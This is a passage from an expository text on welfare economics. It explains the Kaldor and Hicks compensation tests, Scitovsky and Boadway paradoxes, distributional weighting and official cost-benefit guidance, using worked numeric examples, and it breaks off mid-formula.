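Many writers use "Kaldor-Hicks test" for Kaldor's version alone. Hicks later proposed a test based on whether the losers could pay the winners enough to give up the change, and it can give a different result from Kaldor's.

Let x be the present state and y the state after the change. A redistribution of a state is any other way of dividing the same quantities of goods among the same people.

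- Kaldor's test: y passes against x if some redistribution of y would be a Pareto improvement on x.
- Hicks's test: y passes against x if no redistribution of x would be a Pareto improvement on y.

It follows that y passes Hicks's test against x exactly when x fails Kaldor's test against y.

The road passes both tests. Ana and Ben together would pay up to $130,000 for it, and Cora would accept it for $60,000, so they could compensate her and have $70,000 left over. Cora could raise only $20,000 to stop the road. Ana and Ben would presumably want at least $130,000 to go without it, so she could not pay them enough to give it up.

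Now suppose the road is worth only 25 to Ana and 15 to Ben, whether they are buying it or giving it up. Building it fails Kaldor's test, because their combined 40 is less than the 60 Cora would need in compensation. But it passes Hicks's test, because the 20 Cora could pay to stop the road is less than their 40. If the road already exists, tearing it down also fails Kaldor's test, because Cora could not pay the other two the 40 they would need. It passes Hicks's test, because their 40 is less than the 60 Cora would need to leave the road in place. So in this case, whether or not the road exists, changing the situation fails Kaldor's test and passes Hicks's.

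### Compensating and equivalent variation

Hicks introduced two ways to express a person's gain or loss as a sum of money. The compensating variation is the sum the person would have to give up after the change to be as well off as they were before it. The equivalent variation is the sum they would have to receive instead of the change to be as well off as they would be with it. Both are positive for a winner and negative for a loser.

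| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating variation | Willingness to pay to obtain the change | Minus willingness to accept the change |
| Equivalent variation | Willingness to accept to forgo the change | Minus willingness to pay to prevent the change |

Cora's compensating variation for the road is −60, and her equivalent variation is −20. In money terms, Kaldor's test requires the sum of compensating variations to be positive, and Hicks's test requires the sum of equivalent variations to be positive.

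The two measures can differ widely even for a consistent person when only one price changes. Suppose a man has 100 shillings to spend on wheat and cotton and ranks bundles by multiplying the two quantities, so he always spends half his money on each good. Cotton costs 1 shilling a unit, and the price of wheat falls from 4 shillings to 1. At the old price he buys 12.5 units of wheat and 50 of cotton, with a product of 625. At the new price he buys 50 of each, with a product of 2,500.

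If someone then takes 50 shillings from him, he can buy 25 units of each good, and the product is 625 again. His compensating variation is therefore 50. To reach 2,500 at the old prices he would need 200 shillings, enough for 25 units of wheat and 100 of cotton, so his equivalent variation is 100.

A person's equivalent variation for any change is minus their compensating variation for the reverse change. Suppose wheat becomes cheap and then expensive again, and a man's compensating variations for the two changes are +50 and −100 shillings. They add up to −50, although he has ended up where he started. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law says this should puzzle and disturb the reader. The 50 shillings are measured at the low price of wheat and the 100 at the high price, so the shillings in the two figures have different purchasing power.

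Both measures also depend on how much people own. Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". He mentions poor residents of a heavily polluted part of Louisiana, who live there because they lack money, not because they don't mind pollution. A person may also have no finite compensating variation. If no sum would reconcile Cora to the noise, for example, the road fails Kaldor's test however much Ana and Ben gain.

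### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that two states can each pass Kaldor's test against the other. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman later gave a small example, which *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) retells with wheat and cotton. Each pair of numbers below gives a person's wheat first and cotton second.

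| | Adam | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State x | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| State y | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

Adam prefers (1, 1) to (2, 0), and (2, 0) to (1, 0). Eve prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2), and (0, 2) to (0, 1). Moving from x to y is therefore a mixed change, in which Adam loses and Eve gains.

1. In y, Eve could give Adam one unit of cotton. He would then have (1, 1), which he prefers to his (2, 0) in x, and she would have (0, 1), exactly what she had in x. This would be a Pareto improvement on x, so y passes Kaldor's test against x.
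2. In x, Adam could give Eve one unit of wheat. She would then have (1, 1), which she prefers to her (0, 2) in y, and he would have (1, 0), exactly what he had in y. This would be a Pareto improvement on y, so x passes Kaldor's test against y.

A council that adopted every change that passed would move from x to y and then have equally good reason to move back. Both moves fail Hicks's test, so a council using that test would stay in whichever state it started in.

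The reversal occurs only if nobody pays the compensation. If Eve hands over the cotton, Adam has (1, 1) and Eve has (0, 1). Going back to x would then make Adam worse off and Eve no better off.

### Stricter tests

Scitovsky proposed a double test that prevents two states from each being ranked better than the other. On this test, y is better than x if y passes Kaldor's test against x and x fails it against y, or in other words if y passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. The double test leaves x and y unranked in the wheat and cotton example.

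Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that the double test can still fail with three options because it is not transitive. One plan can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. A small example proves this. The middle column shows the ordinal utilities that each of three plans gives Adam and Eve, with Adam's first. Each plan allows one transfer between them, which would produce the utilities in the right column.

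| | As planned | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | (1, 8) | (7, 2) |
| Plan Q | (3, 5) | (2, 9) |
| Plan R | (6, 1) | (4, 6) |

- Q beats P. Q with its transfer gives (2, 9), which is better for both than P's (1, 8). Neither of P's outcomes is at least as good for both people as Q's (3, 5).
- R beats Q. R with its transfer gives (4, 6), which is better for both than Q's (3, 5). Neither of Q's outcomes gives Adam the 6 he gets in R.
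- P beats R. P with its transfer gives (7, 2), which is better for both than R's (6, 1). Neither of R's outcomes gives Eve the 8 she gets in P.

A council that took these votes in turn would go from P to Q to R and back to P, and each step would pass the double test. Gorman suspected that Scitovsky had never pictured anyone using the criterion routinely.

The circle arises because the double test compares everything that one plan could lead to with only the planned outcome of the other. Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, called for comparing all the possibilities on both sides. Each way of redistributing a state's goods would give Adam and Eve some pair of utilities. The outer edge of the set of these pairs is the state's utility frontier, where neither person can gain unless the other loses. By Samuelson's test, y is better than x only if y's frontier lies wholly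 outside x's. This means that for every division of x's goods, some division of y's goods must be a Pareto improvement on it.

This test cannot produce a reversal or a circle. If one frontier lies outside a second and the second lies outside a third, the first lies outside the third. The test also ranks two divisions of the same goods alike, because they have the same frontier. The double test may rank one of them above x and leave the other unranked against x.

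But Samuelson's test leaves many cases unranked. It cannot rank any two of P, Q and R, because each has an outcome that neither of the others can match for both people. Frontiers often cross when a policy increases the supply of one good and reduces that of another, since people with different tastes gain from different goods. The test also requires someone to know what everybody would prefer under every possible division. HET Website notes that this is a heavy demand for information, and market data do not supply that information. Samuelson showed that even if national income rises when all goods are valued at the new prices, the new frontier may not lie outside the old one.

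### Boadway's paradox

Cost-benefit analysts usually estimate each person's compensating variation and add up the results rather than draw utility frontiers. In 1974 Robin Boadway found that these sums can be inconsistent even when Kaldor's test is not.

Let s and t be two ways of dividing the same total quantities of goods, both Pareto optimal for those quantities. Neither passes Kaldor's test against the other, because redistributing the goods cannot produce a Pareto improvement on a division that is already optimal. Suppose relative prices differ between s and t, and let p be the prices in t.

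1. In a move from s to t, a person's compensating variation is the cost at prices p of their bundle in t, minus the least money with which they could be as well off at prices p as they were in s.
2. That least sum is never more than the cost of their old bundle at prices p, because buying the old bundle again is one way to be as well off as before. If they can save money by substituting goods that have become relatively cheaper, the sum is smaller.
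3. So each person's compensating variation is at least the cost of their new bundle minus the cost of their old bundle, both at prices p.
4. Adding over everyone, the new bundles cost exactly as much in total as the old ones, because they contain the same goods. The compensating variations therefore add up to at least zero, and to more than zero if anyone would substitute.

The same argument, with the prices in s, applies to the move back. Both moves then seem to be improvements.

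Suppose there are five units of wheat and four of cotton. Eve cares only about wheat, while Adam ranks bundles by multiplying the two quantities. In division s, Adam has (4, 4) and Eve has (1, 0). In division t, Adam has (1, 4) and Eve has (4, 0). Both divisions are optimal, because Adam has all the cotton and any extra wheat for one must come from the other. A unit of wheat is worth one unit of cotton in s and four in t, where Adam has little wheat. Measuring money in units of cotton gives these compensating variations.

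| | Adam | Eve | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s to t | −8 | +12 | +4 |
| From t to s | +4 | −3 | +1 |

In t, Adam's bundle is worth 8. To be as well off as he was in s, he would need 16, which he would spend on two units of wheat and eight of cotton. Eve's bundle is worth 16, and she would need only 4 to be as well off as before. At the prices in t, she could pay Adam the 8 he is missing and still have 4 more than she needs. But Adam would want eight units of cotton, and there are only four. If Eve paid him, he would bid up the price of cotton, and her surplus would disappear.

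*The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1990) concludes that, if the government can transfer money without side effects, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) shows that the paradox disappears in a compensated equilibrium, in which each person reaches a given level of utility at the lowest cost. The compensating variations from a pure redistribution then add up to zero. This result clarifies the theory, but it doesn't help much with a study that relies on observed market prices.

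Sums of money are consistent under special conditions. They are consistent if there is only one good, or if the policy does not change relative prices, which cost-benefit studies usually assume. They are also consistent if nobody substitutes one good for another when prices change, or if everyone has the same tastes and would spend their money in the same proportions however rich they were.

The false surplus also shrinks quickly as the price change gets smaller. If the price of wheat in the example rises from 1 to p, the compensating variations add up to 4(√p − 1)². At a price of 4 the sum is 4, a third of the value of the wheat that changes hands. At a price of 1.1 it is about 0.01, roughly 2 percent of the value of the wheat traded at that price. A single road hardly affects the price of bread relative to cloth, so the paradox is no reason to distrust the road's total of 70. It is a much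 bigger concern for Kaldor's own example, because repeal of the Corn Laws was meant to make grain cheaper relative to everything else.

The unit of measurement can change the result even when prices stay the same. Suppose Ana would give up $50 for an extra hour of free time and Cora would give up $10. Ana gains $100 from the road and Cora loses $60. If those rates are fixed, Ana's gain is worth 2 hours to her and Cora's loss is worth 6 hours to her. Leaving Ben aside, the road passes the test if compensation would be paid in dollars and fails if it would be paid in hours. Lozada cites a general result of this kind by the economist Kjell Arne Brekke, who concluded that measuring in money favours the people who value money least.

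In Kaldor's division of labour, the economist judges whether production has grown and politicians decide who gets it. Lozada questions this division because, when one good becomes more plentiful and another scarcer, an economist needs prices to say whether total production has risen, and those prices depend partly on who is rich. In the wheat and cotton economy, replacing two units of cotton with one of wheat lowers the value of output at the prices in s and raises it at the prices in t, although s and t differ only in who owns the wheat.

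### How much reversals matter in practice

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have emphasized Scitovsky's result. The legal scholar Richard Markovits argues that the result invalidates Kaldor's test, since a policy and its repeal could both count as efficient. Just and colleagues reply that such reversals require conditions rarely met in practical policy choices.

Their first argument is about normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer. If a policy changes the supply of a normal good, each person's equivalent variation is at least as large as their compensating variation, as with Cora's equivalent variation of −20 and compensating variation of −60. In a reversal, the compensating variations add up to more than zero and the equivalent variations to less than zero, which is impossible if every equivalent variation is at least as large. A reversal therefore requires the good to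 be inferior for somebody, meaning that the person buys less of it as they get richer.

The proof is valid, but it measures every payment in the same good. In Coleman's example, Eve compensates Adam in cotton and Adam compensates Eve in wheat. The example need not involve inferior goods, although Just and colleagues say that it does. Suppose both people value a bundle at the square root of its wheat plus the square root of its cotton. Then one unit of each good is worth 2, two units of a single good are worth about 1.41, and one unit of a single good is worth 1, which gives the rankings in the example. Someone with these preferences buys more of both goods as income rises.

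Their second argument explains the example better. Adam has only wheat and Eve only cotton, although both would prefer a mixture, so in both x and y they could gain by trading. If one acre of land yields one unit of either crop, the economy can also switch freely between the two totals. Reversals disappear once society compares only the best states it can reach with its land and technology. Just and colleagues concede that this does not help if society cannot reach such a state, for instance because the government cannot correct a market failure.

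Scitovsky's original case is harder to dismiss, because the goods in each of his two states were already divided efficiently. Just and colleagues analyze such reversals using the production possibility frontier, the largest combinations of goods that an economy can produce. If a new technology allows more of some goods and no less of any other, no reversal can occur between the best states before and after the change. Reversals require the old and new frontiers to cross. Even then, they argue, governments can usually choose among many sizes and versions of a project. The outer edge of all the resulting frontiers is a single grand frontier, and no reversal occurs between the best points on it.

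Most new technologies push the frontier outward, but a reservoir that floods farmland does not, because it provides more electricity and less food. If engineers could build the reservoir at any size, the government could look for the best size. But an agency that must accept or reject one dam at one site has to compare the frontiers with the dam and without it, and these cross.

Avoiding reversals in this way also has a drawback that Just and colleagues mention only in passing. When two of the best states are on the same frontier, neither passes Kaldor's test against the other, so the test avoids contradiction by leaving them unranked. Boadway's paradox shows that the sum of compensating variations can still be positive in both directions between such states. Reversals are therefore a weak reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis of ordinary projects, but a positive sum is not enough evidence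 in a study of a policy that greatly changes relative prices.

### Losses that the tests allow

In a working draft, Lozada (2021) works out which changes from x to y pass these tests when the total quantities of goods stay the same. Every redistribution of y is then a redistribution of x. If x is not Pareto optimal, one of these redistributions is a Pareto improvement on it, so moving from x to any other division passes Kaldor's test, however bad the new division is. Moving to any Pareto optimal division passes Hicks's test, because no redistribution of the same goods is a Pareto improvement on it.

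In the example of the two people who have ten loaves, eat four each and let two go stale, giving all ten to the first person passes Kaldor's test, because the ten could be split five each, which is better for both than four. It also passes Hicks's test, because (10, 0) wastes nothing. It therefore passes Scitovsky's double test, although the second person is left with nothing to eat. Samuelson's test doesn't rank (4, 4) against (10, 0), since both come from the same ten loaves and have the same frontier.

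A change that increases the total quantities of goods can pass Kaldor's test even though it makes everybody worse off. Suppose Adam and Eve each have two units of wheat and two of cotton, and both rank bundles by multiplying the quantities. A new arrangement raises the totals to five of each good but gives all the wheat to Adam and all the cotton to Eve. Each person's product falls from 4 to 0. The new arrangement still passes Kaldor's test, because an equal division of the new totals would give each person 2.5 of each good and a product of 6.25. It also passes Samuelson's test, because more of every good moves the whole frontier outward. It fails Hicks's test, and therefore the double test, because many divisions of the old goods would be better for both people than the new arrangement.

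This result conflicts with even the weak Pareto principle, which Kaldor had hoped to extend. A defender can answer that Adam and Eve would trade, and that no government would adopt a plan that everyone opposes. Adding up compensating variations also avoids the problem, because a change that makes everyone worse off has a negative total. The example is therefore a stronger objection to judging policies by frontiers or total output than to the sums that cost-benefit studies use.

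A series of decisions can do more damage than any one of them. In his later paper, Lozada describes an economy of apples and bananas with two people, Smith and Jones, and values a change in one fruit in terms of the other. Two successive changes that each pass Kaldor's test take everything Smith owns and give it to Jones. In the same economy, two changes that each pass Hicks's test take almost everything from Jones. The outcome depends on which test the government uses and on who decides which proposals it considers.

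## Arguments for accepting losses that are not compensated

The road passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if Ana and Ben pay Cora nothing, but she gains nothing from a payment they only could have made. Sen raised this objection in 1979, asking why merely possible compensation should make a change an improvement.

Defenders of the test have replied that Cora will gain from other policies, or that the tax system can make up for her loss. Other economists would change the test so that a dollar counts for more when it belongs to a poorer person.

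### Losses that even out over many policies

Hicks put forward a long-run argument in 1941, and the economist Mitchell Polinsky developed it in 1972. Suppose a government adopts every policy whose gains exceed its losses in money. Almost everyone will lose from some of these policies. But if the losses fall more or less at random, each person can expect to come out ahead over the whole series, and the chance of ending up behind approaches zero. DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, calls this a Paretian defence because it promises that everyone gains in the end, whereas a utilitarian could accept permanent losers. (The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner added that losers had in effect consented in advance, which is a separate claim.)

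Suppose each policy gives a person either +3 or −2, with equal probability and independently of every other policy. Someone who gains from k of n policies has a total of 3k − 2(n − k), or 5k − 2n, so she loses overall if she gains from fewer than 40 percent of them.

| Number of policies | Average total per person | Net losers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | about 2% |

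The average total gain grows in proportion to the number of policies, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 policies the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 25, so anyone who has lost overall must be more than two standard deviations below average.

Now suppose that the same half of the population gains every time. After 100 policies, each person in that half is 300 ahead and everyone else is 200 behind. The average gain is still 50, but half the population are net losers, as they were after the first policy.

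The argument can fail even if luck plays a large part. Suppose half the people have a 65 percent chance of gaining from each policy and the other half have a 35 percent chance. On average, a policy still has as many winners as losers. But a person with a 35 percent chance loses 0.25 per policy on average, and her chance of being a net loser rises from about 51 percent after ten policies to about 83 percent after a hundred.

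Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested the argument by simulating series of up to 100 public projects. They chose each project's beneficiaries at random and divided its cost among income groups according to their shares of US income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90 percent of the population had received more than they had paid, and further projects barely raised that figure. The top tenth of earners paid about 70 percent of the costs but had the same chance of benefiting as anyone else, which explains most of the remaining losers. When everyone paid an equal share, everyone came out ahead in most simulations.

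The results held up fairly well when Zerbe and Scott assumed that officials make mistakes. Even when two projects in five cost more than they were worth, 78 percent of people came out ahead on average. The results weakened more when past winners were more likely to win again. Zerbe and Scott modeled this by raising each winner's weight in the next draw by some percentage and lowering each loser's by the same percentage. When that percentage was below 10, at least nine in ten people came out ahead in 91 percent of the simulations. Across all simulations with a percentage below 30, that happened only 60 percent of the time.

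The assumptions in these simulations favor the long-run argument. Zerbe and Scott drew each project's cost at random from between zero and almost its full benefit, so the average project in their main simulation was worth about twice what it cost. They also counted only taxes as losses and spread those over the whole population, which leaves out losses that fall on particular people, such as those who live beside a new road.

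DeMartino gives reasons to think that real losses fall on the same people repeatedly. In the United States, he writes, investors and high earners gained from freer trade, then from looser financial rules and tax changes. Workers who lost their jobs to trade generally did not find work that paid as well. He also cites the rise in inequality, but this is weaker evidence, since inequality can rise while everyone gains. What happened to the workers is more direct evidence, but only a study of the same people across many policies would show how often losses repeat.

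### Harms that later gains cannot offset

Polinsky assumed that no loss or run of losses would be large enough to "bankrupt" a person and end their part in the game. DeMartino answers that many policies cause losses that large. A dam can break up a community. A worker who loses his job to imports may also lose his skills, confidence and health, and lower prices are unlikely to make up for that.

His deeper objection is that some losses have no price. The long-run argument depends on the standard assumption that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. DeMartino imagines a father whose child dies because deregulation has raised the price of a medicine. Hardly any father would be indifferent between having his child and any sum of money. For some other harms, he thinks that the right response is an apology or public recognition, and that treating a payment as full repair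 would trivialise what happened.

This is a good objection to the promise that everyone gains in the end, but less clearly one to the Kaldor-Hicks test. If no sum would make the father accept the loss, the policy fails the test, and an analyst who enters a finite figure for the death has misapplied it. In practice, though, nobody knows beforehand whose child will die. Parents accept small risks to their children for convenience whenever they drive them somewhere, and analysts use choices like these to price the risk. Calculation can't settle whether accepting a risk of death means accepting the death itself, because that is a question about consent.

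The economist Deirdre McCloskey, quoted by DeMartino, defends uncompensated losses by asking which of two societies people would rather be born into. One forbids every innovation that hurts anyone, and incomes stay at $3 a day. The other allows innovation, and incomes reach $137 a day. Most people would choose the second. But they might prefer a third society that allowed cars and helped the blacksmiths who lost their trade, and McCloskey herself mentions a safety net like Norway's. Much of the gain also goes to people other than those who lose, since a blacksmith who loses his trade at fifty may have great-grandchildren who earn $137 a day but will not live to see that income himself.

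### Redistributing through taxes

A council might instead tell Cora that it should choose the road projects with the largest total monetary gain, and that the legislature should use taxes and benefits to correct the distribution of income. On this view, road planning is the wrong way to look after her. Many economists accept this division of labour.

Kaplow and Shavell gave the best-known argument for accepting uncompensated losses in 1994. Taxing high earners discourages work, but so does a legal rule that favours low earners. Suppose an airport can operate under a strict noise rule or a lenient one. The strict rule favours low earners, who tend to live near the runway. There are equal numbers of high and low earners, and the table gives each person's gain in thousands of dollars.

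| | High earner | Low earner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Lenient rule | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Lenient rule, with a tax that moves 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 12 |

Under the strict rule, someone who works her way up from low to high earnings loses 1, because her gain falls from 5 to 4. Under the lenient rule with the tax, she also loses 1, because her gain falls from 6.5 to 5.5. The lenient rule with the tax therefore discourages work no more than the strict rule does, and it leaves both groups 1.5 better off. Redistributing through the noise rule discourages work as a tax would and also sacrifices the larger gain from night flights.

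The argument is sound for income groups, but an income tax can't single out people on Cora's street because it takes no account of where people live. A low earner under the flight path receives the same 4.5 as one ten miles away. If the one under the flight path loses far more than average from the noise, she may still be worse off than under the strict rule.

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow objects that the redistribution often does not follow. Agencies and courts make thousands of decisions, and legislatures do not revise the tax code after each one. Voters may also resist higher taxes because they think people have earned their pre-tax incomes, yet support a bus route or a noise rule that helps the same poor people the taxes would have helped. If legislators never enact the tax, low earners are left with 2 when they could have had 5.

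A defender of the division of labour can reply that voters who oppose the tax would also oppose the strict rule, or would cut benefits to cancel it out. That may be true of a large and visible measure, but it is unlikely to be true of every decision about runways and bus routes, because voters would first have to notice who gained. Kaplow and Shavell show what a well-designed tax could do, but Liscow's objection is about what legislatures actually do, so an official who relies on the division of labour should be able to name the tax change she expects.

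Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the White House should exempt tax and transfer rules from its requirement for cost-benefit analysis. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes their claim that the required analysis fails to give useful guidance. The airport example suggests one reason. Moving 4.5 from one person to another adds nothing to the total, and collecting the tax costs money, so a test that only adds up dollars will reject the transfer, and nobody will redistribute if officials use that test for both projects and transfers.

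### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

If a small change brings a person satisfaction b, and one more dollar would bring her satisfaction m, she will pay at most b/m for the change. An extra dollar usually matters less to a richer person, so m falls as income rises. If two people would benefit equally, the richer one will therefore pay more. If m is proportional to income raised to the power −1.3, someone with four times another person's income will pay about six times as much for the same benefit.

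Suppose the town can run the road past Cora's house or along a street where incomes are four times higher, and the noise would disturb people equally in either place. If Cora would accept the noise for 60, a resident of the richer street would want about 360. A council that adds up dollars will choose Cora's side of town, and it will have the same reason to put the next road there, and then the waste plant. The long-run argument requires losses to fall at random, but losses chosen this way do not. Zerbe and Scott warn of a downward spiral, in which poorer people who suffer large losses can then pay less to avoid the next ones.

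Glick and Lozada (2021) argue in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics favours wealthy people or firms, either because it depends on who owns what at the start or because it rewards political influence and the means to go to court quickly. This criticism is fair when the measure is willingness to pay, but it applies less well to the Pareto criterion. That criterion protects whatever the rich already own, but it also gives a poor person's objection the same force as a rich person's.

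### Weighting the money

One remedy is to multiply each person's gain or loss by a weight that falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, uses this formula:

weight = (national median income / median income of the group)^1.3

Officials first adjust both incomes for household size and make-up, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. The exponent, estimated from a review of international evidence, measures how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. With an exponent of 1.3, a 1 percent rise in income lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1.3 percent.

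Suppose Ana and Ben each earn twice the median and Cora earns half of it. Ana and Ben each have a weight of 0.5^1.3, or about 0.41, and Cora has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46.

| | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | +130 | 0.41 | +53 |
| Cora | −60 | 2.46 | −148 |
| Total | +70 | | −95 |

The road passes when dollars count equally but fails by a wide margin when they are weighted. Any exponent above about 0.56 makes the weighted total negative.

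The result depends much more on how the council measures Cora's loss. If the council uses the 20 she could pay to stop the road, her weighted loss is only 49, and the road narrowly passes. Weights correct for a dollar meaning more to her than to Ana, but someone must still decide whether she has a right to quiet that others must buy.

The road passes the weighted test if Ana and Ben pay Cora 80. Ana and Ben then gain a combined 50, which has a weighted value of about 20, and Cora gains 20, which has a weighted value of about 49. The total is about +70.

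### The case against weights

Economists who favour the division of labour object that refusing the road is an expensive way to help Cora, because it costs Ana and Ben 130 to spare her a loss of 60, or $2.17 for each dollar. If the tax system could get a dollar to her for less than that, all three would be better off with the road and a transfer. Cora's weight is about six times Ana's, so the weighted test would even pass a policy that cost people like Ana $6 for every $1 it brought to people like Cora.

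This is a strong reason to look for a cheaper transfer before rejecting a project, but a weaker reason to ignore the weights when no transfer is coming. In that case, the disagreement again depends on Liscow's question about what legislatures actually do.

Weights also require interpersonal comparisons, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid. Evidence about how people value extra income can inform the exponent, but the formula also assumes that people with equal incomes get equal satisfaction from another pound, an assumption Robbins considered ethical. Unweighted analysis makes such comparisons too, because adding up dollars gives everyone a weight of 1. Zerbe and Scott, who defend unweighted analysis, call the attempt to avoid interpersonal comparisons "unnecessary, unwarranted, and impossible".

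Pigou's warning that money measures satisfaction only for small sums also applies to weighted money. Weighting the whole 60 at Cora's present income exaggerates her loss, because she would become richer as she received it. Ana would become poorer as she paid her 100, so weighting it all at her present income understates her gain. Both errors favour Cora, so the true weighted gap is smaller than 95.

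A more practical difficulty is finding out who ultimately gains or loses. A rule that raises a factory's costs may hurt its owners, workers or customers, who have different incomes. A new station may save poor tenants time, but their landlords may then raise the rent. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modelling and data problems that distributional weights raise for American regulators. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into others. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, however, maintains that many US federal agencies could use weights and that doing so would counter a bias against people on low incomes.

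The American advocacy group CPAC objects on political grounds, arguing that weights and similar measures put distributional goals ahead of an objective balance of costs and benefits. An official who can choose the weights can indeed often choose the result. Publishing a formula limits that freedom, as does requiring the official to report the unweighted total too.

### Official rules in the United States and Britain

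Circular A-4 is the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to US federal agencies on how to analyse regulations. In November 2023, OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 version with one that, among other changes, let agencies weight benefits and costs according to the value of an extra dollar at different incomes. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025.

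On 31 January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) similarly replaced the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes with the 1992 version. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no later memorandum on Circular A-4 as of July 2026, so the 2003 version still applied. It calls for agencies to describe separately how a regulation affects different groups, and it does not include the 2023 option of weighting by income.

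In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said, in a rule on gas turbines, that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it considered other methods. It would still estimate the cut in emissions. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the Clean Air Act requires the agency to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against such values, so the change does not alter the legal test. But it removes those health benefits from any dollar total, which leaves analysts no dollar value to weight.

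Britain's new Green Book guidance more strongly encourages officials to use distributional weights where they are relevant, a change that Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes. If a proposal's effects on different groups are small, officials can describe them in words. If the effects are significant, officials should work out what each group gains and loses, perhaps in unweighted money terms. If redistribution is one of the aims, or the effects are very large, they should also estimate the effects on each group's welfare.

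HM Treasury does not base the decision on a total alone, whether weighted or unweighted. It tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its benefits fall below some multiple of its costs, and it accepts that a proposal may be worth the money even if its measured costs exceed its measured benefits, since some benefits have no price. Officials who use weights must show the unweighted estimate next to the weighted one. For the road, they would have to present both +70 and −95.

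## Paying compensation to those who lose

Cora receives no money whether the figure is +70 or −95. Vilfredo Pareto thought that a government making economic policy should consider compensation only if somebody actually pays it. Some writers credit him with an early version of the Kaldor-Hicks test because of an article on free competition that he published in 1894. But Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), in *Pareto's compensation principle*, found that he had insisted on actual payment in that article.

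On this view, the road counts as an improvement only if Cora is paid, so the cost of paying her becomes part of the policy. Schmitz and Zerbe warn in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* (2008) that this cost can turn a highly desirable project into a highly undesirable one. They prefer to justify cost-benefit analysis by the long-run argument.

### What it takes to pay Cora

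The council has to know who loses. Cora is easy to find because she lives beside the route. It is harder to find the owner of a petrol station on the old road who will sell less fuel, or a tenant across town whose rent goes up because the new road makes his street convenient.

The council also has to know how much each neighbour loses. Only Cora knows that she would accept the noise for 60, and if the council asks her, she has good reason to answer 90. The council could instead estimate the losses from how far house prices fell beside other new roads. But that gives an average, and paying everyone the average would overpay a neighbour who is hard of hearing and underpay a light sleeper.

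Ana and Ben paid Cora directly in the earlier example, but a council would normally raise the money through taxes, which lead people to work less or spend effort avoiding them. Suppose each dollar raised costs the economy $1.30, the dollar itself plus 30 cents of lost activity. Paying Cora 60 then costs 78. That leaves 52 of the 130 that Ana and Ben gain, compared with 70 if raising the money cost nothing extra.

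False claims for compensation can cost more than the taxes do. Suppose two of Cora's neighbours don't mind the noise, but their houses are as close to the road as hers and the council cannot tell which of the three households the noise bothers. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| People who claim | Paid out | Left of the 130 if a dollar costs 1.00 | Left of the 130 if a dollar costs 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
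| Cora | 60 | 70 | 52 |
| Cora and one neighbour | 120 | 10 | −26 |
| Cora and both neighbours | 180 | −50 | −104 |

Even without the extra cost of taxation, paying all three costs 180, which is more than the 130 gained. If Ana and Ben pay the bill, they are 50 worse off than with no road. The gains and losses still add up to +70, because each neighbour receives 60 without having lost anything, but the result is a mixed change with different losers.

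The council could investigate each claim, but that costs money too. Or it could offer soundproof windows instead of cash. A neighbour who sleeps through the noise has less reason to ask for them, though he might want them for warmth. The windows fully compensate Cora only if they are worth at least 60 to her, and they don't reduce the noise in her garden.

Compensation can also lead people to expose themselves to the loss. Suppose the council pays whoever lives beside the road when it opens. A builder can choose between two plots, and the one beside the route is 10 cheaper. Without compensation, buyers would pay him 60 less for a house there because of the noise, so he would build on the other plot. If the council compensates them, they no longer need a discount, so he builds beside the road and saves 10, while the noise does another 60 of harm. Paying only people who lived there before the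 council announced the route removes this incentive, provided nobody hears about the route early.

### Weights based on the cost of moving money

Hicks acknowledged in 1939 that practical ways of compensating people, such as changing their taxes, would usually reduce production, and that economists had to take this loss into account. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) accounts for it by multiplying each person's gain or loss by what it costs the government to make someone at that income level one dollar better off through the tax system.

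If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would be exactly $1 at every income. But people respond to taxes, and their responses change how much tax the government collects:

g(y) = 1 + FE(y)

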